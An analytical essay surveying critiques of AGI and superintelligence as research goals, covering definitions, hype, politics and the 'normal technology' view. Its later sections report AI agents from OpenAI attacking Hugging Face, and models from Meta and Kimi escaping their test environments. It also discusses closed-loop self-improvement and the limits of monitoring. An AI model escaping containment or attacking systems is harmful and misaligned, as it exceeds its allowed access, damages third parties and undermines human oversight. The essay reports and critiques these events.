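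*Generality debt* also covers the question of why anyone wants generality. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that research programmes and funding agencies should explain why general intelligence is valuable, and seriously consider that it may not be. A company could answer by pointing to its customers, but the question would be harder for a public research programme with "AGI" in its title.

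### How goals win, and who chooses them

A field may also adopt a goal because of luck or money rather than merit, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. Their best example is deep learning, the method behind today's models. Researchers neglected it for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, and its revival in the 2010s owed a lot to the availability of suitable chips. They see similar risks in the race for top benchmark scores, including scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he designed as a corrective but which they think have become another contest for headlines.

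The remaining trap is "normalized exclusion", in which the people who set the goals leave out experts from other fields and the people who will live with the results. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies now have most of the say. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) describes the effect on small firms that build language tools, such as Lesan for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. When Meta announced a single model that could translate two hundred languages, fifty-five of them African, potential investors told some of these firms to close. The investors may have been right if Meta's model translated Amharic better than Lesan's, but they could not have known that from an announcement.

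Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific language. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly among them, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals.

The first of these is the most useful, but it needs to be more specific. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), a study that cites the paper, concludes that a position paper changes research when it gives others something concrete to build on, test or dispute. A reviewer can't reject a vague proposal using only the phrase "highly specific". They could if every claim of progress towards AGI had to state which definition it uses and what result would count against it.

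### A system with no stated operating conditions

Gebru objects to the goal on safety grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined one. Gebru had put it more strongly in The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), which reported that she called the attempt to build AGI "an inherently unsafe practice".

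The standard methods begin with a specification, which defines failure so that a tester can look for it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post by a safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, gives the example of a bridge that must not fall down, or sway by more than a set amount, under a stated load of traffic in stated winds. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* uses a metal rod, which a manufacturer might rate to hold a certain weight for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Regulators similarly approve a drug for a named illness at a stated dose.

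Consider a program that transcribes medical appointments, and a general assistant.

| | Appointment transcriber | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | recordings of doctors and patients | any text, picture or recording |
| Correct output | the words that they spoke | depends on the request, and people may disagree |
| Operating conditions | chosen languages, microphones and noise levels | none stated |
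| Basic test | compare the transcript with the recording | find a judge for each kind of answer |

Suppose testers choose 3,000 appointments at random from the clinics that will use the transcriber and find no dangerous mistakes. They can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such mistakes is below about one in a thousand appointments, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one in the sample. This holds only for appointments like those in the sample. If the transcriber is moved to a noisy emergency ward, they will have to test it again.

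With the general assistant, the testers have no such collection to sample from. Users might ask it to explain a lease, say whether a mole looks dangerous or help answer an angry letter from a sister. After release the company can sample real conversations, but these will cover only the uses people have found so far, and people will keep finding others. Three thousand good answers about leases are no evidence that the assistant can assess moles. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the same complaint about the goal itself, saying AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically".

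Gebru's example supports her case less well than it seems to. She contrasts ordinary speech recognition, where input and output are well defined, with Whisper, an OpenAI model that both transcribes and translates. Doctors have used Whisper for patient notes, and it has invented text. It turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a statement that he had a "terror knife" and had killed people. But Whisper is still a fairly narrow product that turns speech into text. It probably invents text more because of how it generates its output than because its task is poorly defined. Because the task is defined, anyone with the recording can tell that the text was invented. Gebru adds that some users do not keep the recordings, but that would be just as bad a decision with a narrower tool.

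### What loose goals have done for science

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to the opposing view that AGI is a good north star and only needs better definitions. They credit Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI with separating disagreements that earlier accounts had run together, and they cannot rule out an account that avoids the traps. They still reject the view, arguing that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such hopes and fears that even a careful definition would feed hype.

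Hendrycks and colleagues published a careful definition of AGI later the same year. Anybody can dispute its scores ability by ability, which largely answers the complaint about bad science. But it does little to curb hype, because a headline writer can report that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI and leave out the ten scores behind the number.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is considerably vaguer than AGI. They point out that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers, but these methods apply only once someone has specified the technology and the people it is meant to serve. People who favour AGI as a distant aim can make the same defence if they set themselves precise tasks on the way.

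An idea can be useful because its meaning is unsettled. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite an argument that disagreement about the meaning of privacy is desirable, since it lets the idea adapt as technology and society change. They also accept that a strong consensus on one broad goal may sometimes be crucial, as with the climate crisis.

AI itself began with a goal of this sort. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The organisers conjectured that people could describe every aspect of learning, or any other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody has yet produced those descriptions, but the field that grew out of the meeting has produced chess programs, speech recognition and machine translation. DeepMind's founders also wanted AGI from the start,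 and the company went on to build AlphaFold, whose developers had the very exact task of predicting protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

A distant aim can therefore attract money and talented people while narrower aims determine their daily work. These cases do not show that the distant aim was necessary, because the same people might have done as well with a different one. The long neglect of deep learning shows that shared enthusiasm can also keep good ideas out. Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that a vague goal must harm the science done in its name.

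The record of general language models is a separate argument against Gebru's comparison with vehicles. She says nobody designs a vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land and by sea. Such a vehicle would be bad at everything, but general language models are not. Ten years ago a company that wanted to translate its contracts, summarise its reports and sort its customers' complaints needed three programs. One language model can now do all three, and for widely spoken languages it usually does them better than those programs did. Developers might never have discovered this if they had insisted on a specification for each job first.

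Some of the most capable AI is still specialised. *Keep The Future Human* notes that systems for scientific prediction and for games are narrow and superhuman at their tasks. Narrow systems can also be combined to cover a broad range of tasks. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how task-focused services could add up to superintelligent ability while following normal software engineering practice. Gebru wants something similar on a small scale, a federation in which a customer could reach the Ghanaian and Ethiopian language firms through one interface. Engineers could test each service against its own specification, but they would also have to test the combinations, and a hundred services form 4,950 pairs before counting larger combinations.

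### Testing by threat and by use

AI companies already test general models without a full specification. One method is to start from a threat, for example by testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into a protected network. The company's safety rules determine what it must do about a bad result. This method partly answers Gebru and Torres, because testers can define a harm without listing every legitimate use. Bridge engineers similarly plan for a lorry's weight without needing to know its cargo.

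A weight limit covers everything that might cross a bridge, but no limit on a single quantity does the same for everything a language model might write. A list of threats includes only those that somebody has thought of, and *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* warns that people are still discovering whole classes of failure in language models. Patients do not choose their words to make a transcriber fail, but an attacker will try thousands of requests to find one that works, so a low failure rate in a random sample is weak evidence that an attack will fail.

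The other method is to start from a particular use. Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argues that AI is a component, and that safety belongs to the system people build around it. A hospital could keep the recordings, have a doctor check and sign each transcript, and test the whole arrangement on its own wards. Regulators of railways and aircraft already ask for evidence that a system is safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. This approach works well for the hospital but poorly for a member of the public using a chatbot alone, because no doctor checks the chatbot's answers.

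It is weaker still for the machine the companies say they want. The post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* imagines an "AGI Jeff Bezos" that founds and runs an innovative company by itself. Nobody can say what it should be doing at any given moment, and the post calls that "the whole point", since an owner who could write the specification would not need the machine to think of the business. The owner could still forbid fraud and test for it. He could also limit its spending and have people approve its larger decisions, but each of those limits would reduce the independence he wanted.

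## The case that the goal is promotion or belief

Investors have put enormous sums into AGI and superintelligence, although researchers cannot agree on what either word means. Some critics, several of them sociologists or scholars of culture, find this unsurprising because they think the vagueness is useful to the companies. They claim that the goal attracts money, draws attention away from the harm AI does now, makes one future look unavoidable, and descends from a quasi-religious tradition. Critics often make these claims together, but any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

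### Raising money

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think this vagueness lets technology executives collect billions from investors and the public without having to answer for results. They cite Eric Schmidt, who has said we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can yet show that he is wrong, because the emissions are happening now but the
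promised solution would come later.

Research on the sociology of expectations suggests how such promises work. It studies how claims about a future technology change what people do before the technology exists. As Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, explains, a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. For AGI, the process might go like this:

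1. A company announces that it is building AGI.
2. Investors who fear missing out pay for computers, and ambitious researchers join.
3. The money produces better models, which the company presents as steps towards AGI.
4. Rivals adopt the same goal to keep their own staff and investors, and governments start to plan for it.
5. The next round of funding is easier to raise, because so many people are already acting on the promise.

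Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds a reason why a vague promise may do better than an exact one. A product such as insulin has one job, so its backers find it hard to recover if it fails. AGI can mean new medicines to one investor and cheap labour to another, so its backers can change the story when one version disappoints. He calls this "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation set so far ahead that hardly anyone can check them now. In September 2024, for example, Altman spoke of reaching superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which could mean March 2030 (two thousand days) or June 2038 (five thousand).

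Not everything the companies promise is so elastic, since OpenAI has put dates on its targets for automating research.

Belsunces Gonçalves cites Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology start-up. But OpenAI also had ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history, and an investor might have bought shares for that reason alone. Comparing OpenAI with companies that had similar products and growth but never mentioned AGI could help separate the effect of the product from the effect of talk about AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves does not attempt this, and there may be too few such companies to try.

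The promise could still be true even if it did raise the money. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, came true partly because chip makers believed it and for decades planned their factories and spending around it.

### Drawing attention from present harms

O'Sullivan's main concern in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) is that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm AI is already doing. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices calculate workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. He also describes the people, mostly in poorer countries, who spend their days looking at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He argues that unions and labour laws could help these workers now, but that public debate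 about AI and work jumps straight to whether AGI will eliminate all jobs, and that these workers' conditions seem trivial when compared with human extinction.

These harms are real whether or not superintelligence is coming, but it is harder to show that talk of superintelligence causes people to neglect them. O'Sullivan mainly points to the special attention governments have given future systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, put its firmest duties on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a task force on extreme risks, and the European Union's AI Act has a section on systemic risks. But O'Sullivan acknowledges that the American order also dealt with civil rights and labour, and that the European law tries to regulate present harms, so one law can address both. His case would be stronger if he could show that officials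 did less about warehouse conditions as they did more about extinction risks, but he gives no figures for this, and low-paid workers were easy to ignore long before governments took an interest in superintelligence.

Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped motivate the House of Representatives to vote in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Had it become law, it would have blocked state rules on both biased hiring software and catastrophic risk, setting back critics who worry about present harms as well as those who worry about extinction.

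### Making one future look inevitable

Barkett compares two essays published within weeks of each other in 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. They differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett finds that they persuade in much the same way. Each writer acknowledges the risks or the danger of sounding like a prophet, but still prophesies. Each presents advanced AI as the next stage in a long human story, and makes companies like his own seem necessary while hardly mentioning them.

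Altman's essay is the better example. He runs through the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and says the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked". As Barkett points out, this leaves out the decisions of particular companies to spend money on one kind of system when they could have spent it on another.

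Barkett's reading of Amodei is less convincing. Barkett quotes him as writing that humanity was heading towards democracy and Enlightenment values, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is writing there about political values, not AGI, and he explicitly stops short of calling the outcome inevitable. Barkett tests a hedge by whether it narrows the claims that follow, which is fair, and thinks Amodei's hedges fail. But Barkett also credits him with a real effort to identify what would slow AI down, such as missing data, human institutions and the time physical experiments take.

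Barkett's analysis also has no comparison group. A campaigner for nuclear fusion or a malaria vaccine might well use the same techniques, and nobody would conclude that the vaccine was a fantasy. Barkett acknowledges that the method cannot show whether readers were persuaded, and says Amodei's contradictions are not evidence of bad faith.

O'Sullivan is less forgiving, and thinks technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us". Each company can justify going faster by pointing to a rival that might be less careful. He also notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. In his view, a date like that is close enough to justify investment but far enough away to delay holding anyone accountable for the prediction.

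This is a good reason to distrust a forecast whose date keeps moving, but some forecasters have named a year and kept to it, so others can check it. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Company leaders also don't always describe the race as unstoppable. Altman and Brockman asked for agreed limits on it in November 2026.

O'Sullivan's main political point holds despite these objections because, as he says, it does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, and a requirement that developers demonstrate safety before deployment. Someone who expected superintelligence next year could support all of these proposals, probably with more urgency.

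### A quasi-religious inheritance

Religious language is common in discussions of AGI. Hanna and Bender report that Ilya Sutskever used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around OpenAI's office. They describe a belief in a "robot god" that will either rescue humanity or wipe it out, depending on whether its makers give it the right values. The title of Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) borrows the word "eschatology" from theology, where it means the doctrine of the last things. He says the intense excitement about AGI makes him suspicious.

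O'Sullivan traces the idea's history from the 1950s, when nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation treated intelligence as pure calculation. I. J. Good then added the idea of a machine that improves itself. Later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the online community around him developed elaborate theories of how such a machine might behave, and Bostrom made those theories respectable. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, paid for much research on AI safety. O'Sullivan compares Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theologians, brilliant and intricate but cut off from the machines that engineers were building. He grants that their work clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later proved useful.

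*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper by Gebru and Torres, traces much of the motivation for AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to a page about it from DAIR, Gebru's institute. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, their followers hope to transcend human biology with technology, secure an immense future for intelligent life, or work out by reason the best use of money and effort. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading figure in Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' hope of breeding better people survives in the effort to build superior beings, and that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders avoid accountability.

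The argument is about movements, and applying it to every engineer would be unfair. Globaia's guide to the paper notes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with one of them holds all its views.

The history of eugenics matters when somebody claims that superior minds ought to replace ours, because it shows what similar ideas about superior people led to. It has much less bearing on whether superintelligence is a coherent target. Statistical correlation is a valid method even though Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed it, and researchers now use it to measure racial discrimination. A resemblance to religion doesn't settle much either, since a sober warning about nuclear war also includes an apocalypse and a plea to change our ways.

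### President Trump's "super intelligence"

The word acquired a new political use on 22 September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'" (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he’s renaming AI to ‘super intelligence’*). In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Slashdot, 2026, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*). He had used social media polls to choose the name, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, found no other consultation in the order he signed a week after the speech. In one poll, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence".

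The order renamed AI but kept its existing federal definition, the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The new term therefore includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, so an email spam filter probably counts. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

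Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already meant a hypothetical machine that exceeds human abilities. A federal official who wants to warn about such a machine now needs another word for it.

Politico described Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The White House announced the order alongside an industry accord. Robles reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

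Critics of the industry also criticized the old name, "artificial intelligence." In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) says that John McCarthy and his colleagues used the term in a 1955 funding request, and that McCarthy chose it largely to set the project apart from cybernetics, a rival field. Sinha thinks both the old and new names encourage people to mistake software for a mind, and so to write bad laws. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) treats the renaming as part of a three-year branding exercise that keeps attention on AI's future and away from its present problems.

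Trump's order is clear evidence that politicians find the word useful, but it only partly fits O'Sullivan's account. O'Sullivan describes a distant, frightening machine that makes the companies look indispensable, whereas Trump used the word to praise products already on sale. Opponents use it to frighten people into stopping the companies. Since the word serves all three purposes, its popularity probably comes more from its prestige than from any one group's strategy.

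### The evidence on motive

Some people, including Good in 1965 and Goertzel's circle around 2000, held these beliefs when there was almost no money in them. Legg's 2011 forecast is slightly weaker evidence, because by then he had a start-up that needed investors. These cases show that the idea did not begin as a sales pitch. But they are little evidence about the thousands of people who joined the field after ChatGPT, when believing in AGI had become good for a career.

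People who resign in alarm give up something for their beliefs. Sinha mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone who was only pretending to believe this would have had little reason to leave. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes and some evidence of what the colleagues he talked to every day believe, but it cannot show what the executives who stayed believe.

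Anthropic's surveys, published in October 2026, cover many more people. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future. The staff may know more about where the technology is heading, but people who expect great things from AI are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who responded may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who did not. The result also does not show how many staff expect superintelligence, because a Nobel-level discovery in one field would fall far short of it.

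Critics point to timing. Masayoshi Son promised President Trump AGI in January 2025 while helping to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Three months later his company, SoftBank, led OpenAI's record funding round. Son's investment weakens the suspicion that his promise was mere promotion, because people don't usually put billions into a story they know to be false. However, an investor who also depends on other people's money has his own reasons to sound confident.

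Belsunces Gonçalves says more generally that shifting forecasts of AGI often reflect funding cycles and competition. He lists several forecasts but does not check whether they became bolder when a company needed money. In his list, Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google and does not have to raise venture capital, expected AGI to begin around 2030, later than the earliest date Amodei gave. The contrast is suggestive, but it involves only two people, who may simply disagree.

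A proper test would also need to allow for how often these companies have something to sell. If a company has six evenly spaced launches or funding rounds a year, and a critic counts any bold claim made within a month before or after one, then a claim made on any day of the year would look suspicious. Believers also have reasons to speak up at such moments. If nine in ten promoters would make a bold claim before a funding round, and eight in ten believers would too, then hearing such a claim should raise an undecided listener's confidence that it is promotion only from 50% to about 53%.

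O'Sullivan's best example is the struggle at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that it was "never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The episode shows that Microsoft's money mattered more than the board's formal authority. But an employee who sincerely believed that OpenAI should be the one to build AGI might also have wanted Altman back. O'Sullivan treats both the companies' promises and their warnings as salesmanship, so it is hard to think of anything they could say that would count against his theory.

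### What sincerity and profit can settle

Most of this evidence fits a mixture of belief and self-interest, but motives reveal less about whether the companies' claims are true than either side tends to assume. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, and it may be right. A trial can test the claim, and the company's motives hardly matter once the results are in. The same is true of a claim that a specific AI system can do a specific task. Motive matters much more for a forecast nobody can check yet, because we have to rely on the forecaster's judgement, and people judge badly when they stand to gain from one answer.

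Whether people sincerely believe in AGI is a separate question from whether the goal is coherent. Believers may disagree about what AGI is, just as members of a congregation can pray with conviction for the kingdom of heaven while picturing very different places. A cynic could also sell investors a well-defined machine that he had no intention of building.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks sincere belief is a greater danger than promotion. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he doubts that the labs can build superintelligence at all, but argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. His example is the attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. By his account, OpenAI gave the agents dangerous features,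 removed restrictions and contained them poorly because it wanted a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. He allows that OpenAI's interest in going public may have added to the pressure. But the more he talks to sources connected to these companies, the more he thinks that futurist commitments drive their irresponsible behaviour. His readers cannot check those conversations, and a company that wanted only to impress investors might have run the same test.

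The two explanations call for different responses. If executives are exaggerating to raise money, the usual remedies for misleading investors should help, because they penalize lying. They would do little to restrain a believer, who could sign an honest statement of what he expects and keep running the same experiments. If Newport is right, outsiders need the power to inspect those experiments and stop the reckless ones.

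## The case that AI is advancing but superintelligence does not follow

Newport thinks the labs cannot build superintelligence, but he does not think today's AI is weak. Other critics share both opinions. *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, describes language models as "already extremely good" and predicts a year or more of rapid progress, but doubts that the models will keep accelerating that progress on their own. These critics reject the inference from each new ability to eventual superintelligence, and think each step of that inference needs its own evidence.

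Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed this position most fully. They first set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

### AI as a normal technology

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier inventions did. A normal technology can still be important. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and Narayanan compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. *AI is not normal technology* grants that adoption is slow and that benchmarks can mislead, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

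Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades because they distinguish invention from innovation and adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and adoption comes when many law firms use the tool. An AI company can invent a model on its own, but adoption requires others to retrain staff, reorganise work and sometimes change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

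Their main opponents are the AI Futures Project, the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself into superintelligence within a few years. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but a study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals buying it. That figure is compatible with the low share of working hours spent using AI, because a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a week counts as a user but adds very little to the hours.

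The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that the labs adopt their own models immediately, and an intelligence explosion would begin in the labs, so slow adoption in hospitals would not delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because it is about AI's effects on the world. Their argument therefore gives a reason to think superintelligence would change the world slowly, but little reason to think nobody will build it.

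### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that people confuse capability with power. Capability is a property of the AI system, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people connect the system to. A chatbot becomes more powerful, but no more capable, when its owner gives it the password to a bank account.

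Kapoor and Narayanan find both ideas in Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments require someone's permission. People can withhold that permission however capable the system is, so Kapoor and Narayanan see no critical point at which humanity must lose control. The Carnegie Endowment similarly summarises Kapoor's two objections to *AI 2027*: today's systems are not on course for general intelligence, and even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices.

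Kapoor and Narayanan also contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some well-known commentators called it AGI while others saw marginal improvements. Knowing who was right would not have helped a business decide whether to use o3.

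If no threshold brings sudden effects, a country gains little by crossing one first. President Trump took the opposite view in a speech to the UN, quoted by Sinha: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins." In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones, and they argued that a few months matter little in a process that takes decades. They thought the country that used AI most effectively would have the advantage. This conclusion depends heavily on slow adoption. If a new model could transform an army or a research programme within weeks, a six-month lead would matter a great deal.

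Capability is distinct from power but can lead to it. If one firm lets an AI agent trade without waiting for approval, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same, and the pressure will grow as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the incentive for oversight to prevail, because businesses lose by deploying AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulators to strengthen that incentive where necessary. A capable system might also gain access that nobody meant to give it. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restrictions can control systems near the human level, but compares relying on them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on ordinary internet security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

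### Narayanan's statements of 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) separated four developments that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He compared this to explorers using one name for a distant group of islands, which does no harm until they get close and have to decide where to land.

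He argued that none of the four implies any other. A company might automate its AI research and still have nothing humanlike, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and nobody has a clear test for creativity. He accepted that AGI has already arrived in one sense, because he thought existing models could transform the economy without further improvement. But he expected that fitting them into workplaces would take a couple of decades, and that a better model would not remove most of the obstacles.

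One obstacle is reliability. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at seven kinds of task in ten, and a firm could safely give it those seven. Another agent with the same score might fail at random on 30% of its attempts at every kind of task. If a job had ten steps and the failures were independent, the second agent would finish the job without a mistake less than 3% of the time.

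Narayanan thinks many tasks have limits that more intelligence cannot remove. No machine will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's conditions grow too large. He also argues that people are usually limited by their learning and tools, not their biology. If AI is another such tool, progress in AI also makes people more capable, so the comparison that matters is between people using AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people using AI can stay ahead. OpenAI proposed the same comparison as its test for superintelligence in April 2026. In chess, however, even a grandmaster now has little to add to the best programs.

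In September, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart that showed AI doing more and more of the company's research tasks. He objected that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating every task would still not automate the whole process or guarantee faster progress. He argued that people would remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. In July he had said there was "a very long way to go" to humanlike AI. In his September response, he set aside AI's present weaknesses in creativity and judgement because it might soon overcome them. His case now depends less on what AI cannot do and more on how research and institutions work.

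He does see a danger in a closed loop, where AI builds its own successors without human involvement, because people could lose control of the process. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He later made the wider case in an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

### Newport's argument

Newport says in his September essay that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough". The labs expect their models to work out the missing steps by programming better versions of themselves. He regards this as a way to talk about science fiction without going into the technical details.

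He gives few technical details. He says that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", but nobody knows how such a machine would be designed, so it is hard to count the missing innovations. If we are as ignorant as he says, we should also be unsure how far away it is. His argument works better against a company that promises superintelligence within three years, because the company claims to know much more than he does and so needs more evidence.

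His argument about present harm does not depend on any of this. He compares OpenAI's experiment, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. Millions of programmers use similar agents every day with few problems. He attributes the damage to how OpenAI equipped and contained its agents, which didn't have to be superintelligent to cause it. He expects more "cyber mayhem" and thinks the labs could avoid it by following ordinary research safety procedures.

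He also wants people to stop treating AI and language models as the same thing. Systems that play games, study proteins or drive cars have very little to do with language models, so he thinks governments could restrain OpenAI and Anthropic without stopping AI progress in general.

Readers raised two useful objections below the essay. One pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had also escaped their test environments, so the beliefs of people at OpenAI and Anthropic could not be the whole explanation. Meta also says it is pursuing superintelligence, which weakens the point a little. Another reader thought that large swarms of ordinary agents could do immense harm just because they act faster than people can repair the damage. This makes it harder to separate mayhem from catastrophe, since an attack that shut down a country's hospitals would be a catastrophe however unintelligent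 the attacker was.

The Hugging Face attack supports Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction because the agents' power to do harm came from OpenAI's choices. It also complicates the distinction, since a less capable system in the same poorly contained environment would probably have done less damage.

### One theorem and four claims

A single result from November 2026 can support claims of very different strength. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Someone impressed by the news might go on to say any of the following:

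1. A model proved the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The model can do most of a mathematician's work.
3. Systems like it will exceed all human experts by 2035.
4. A superintelligence will remake the world.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. Those programs cannot show how much of the work Claude did. Showing that would require the record of what Alpöge asked and what Claude replied.

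Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose problems, teach, referee papers and explain why results are true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) reported on an AI proof of a conjecture weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, and that human experts had explained this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. A list of theorems a model has proved doesn't show whether the model can explain them.

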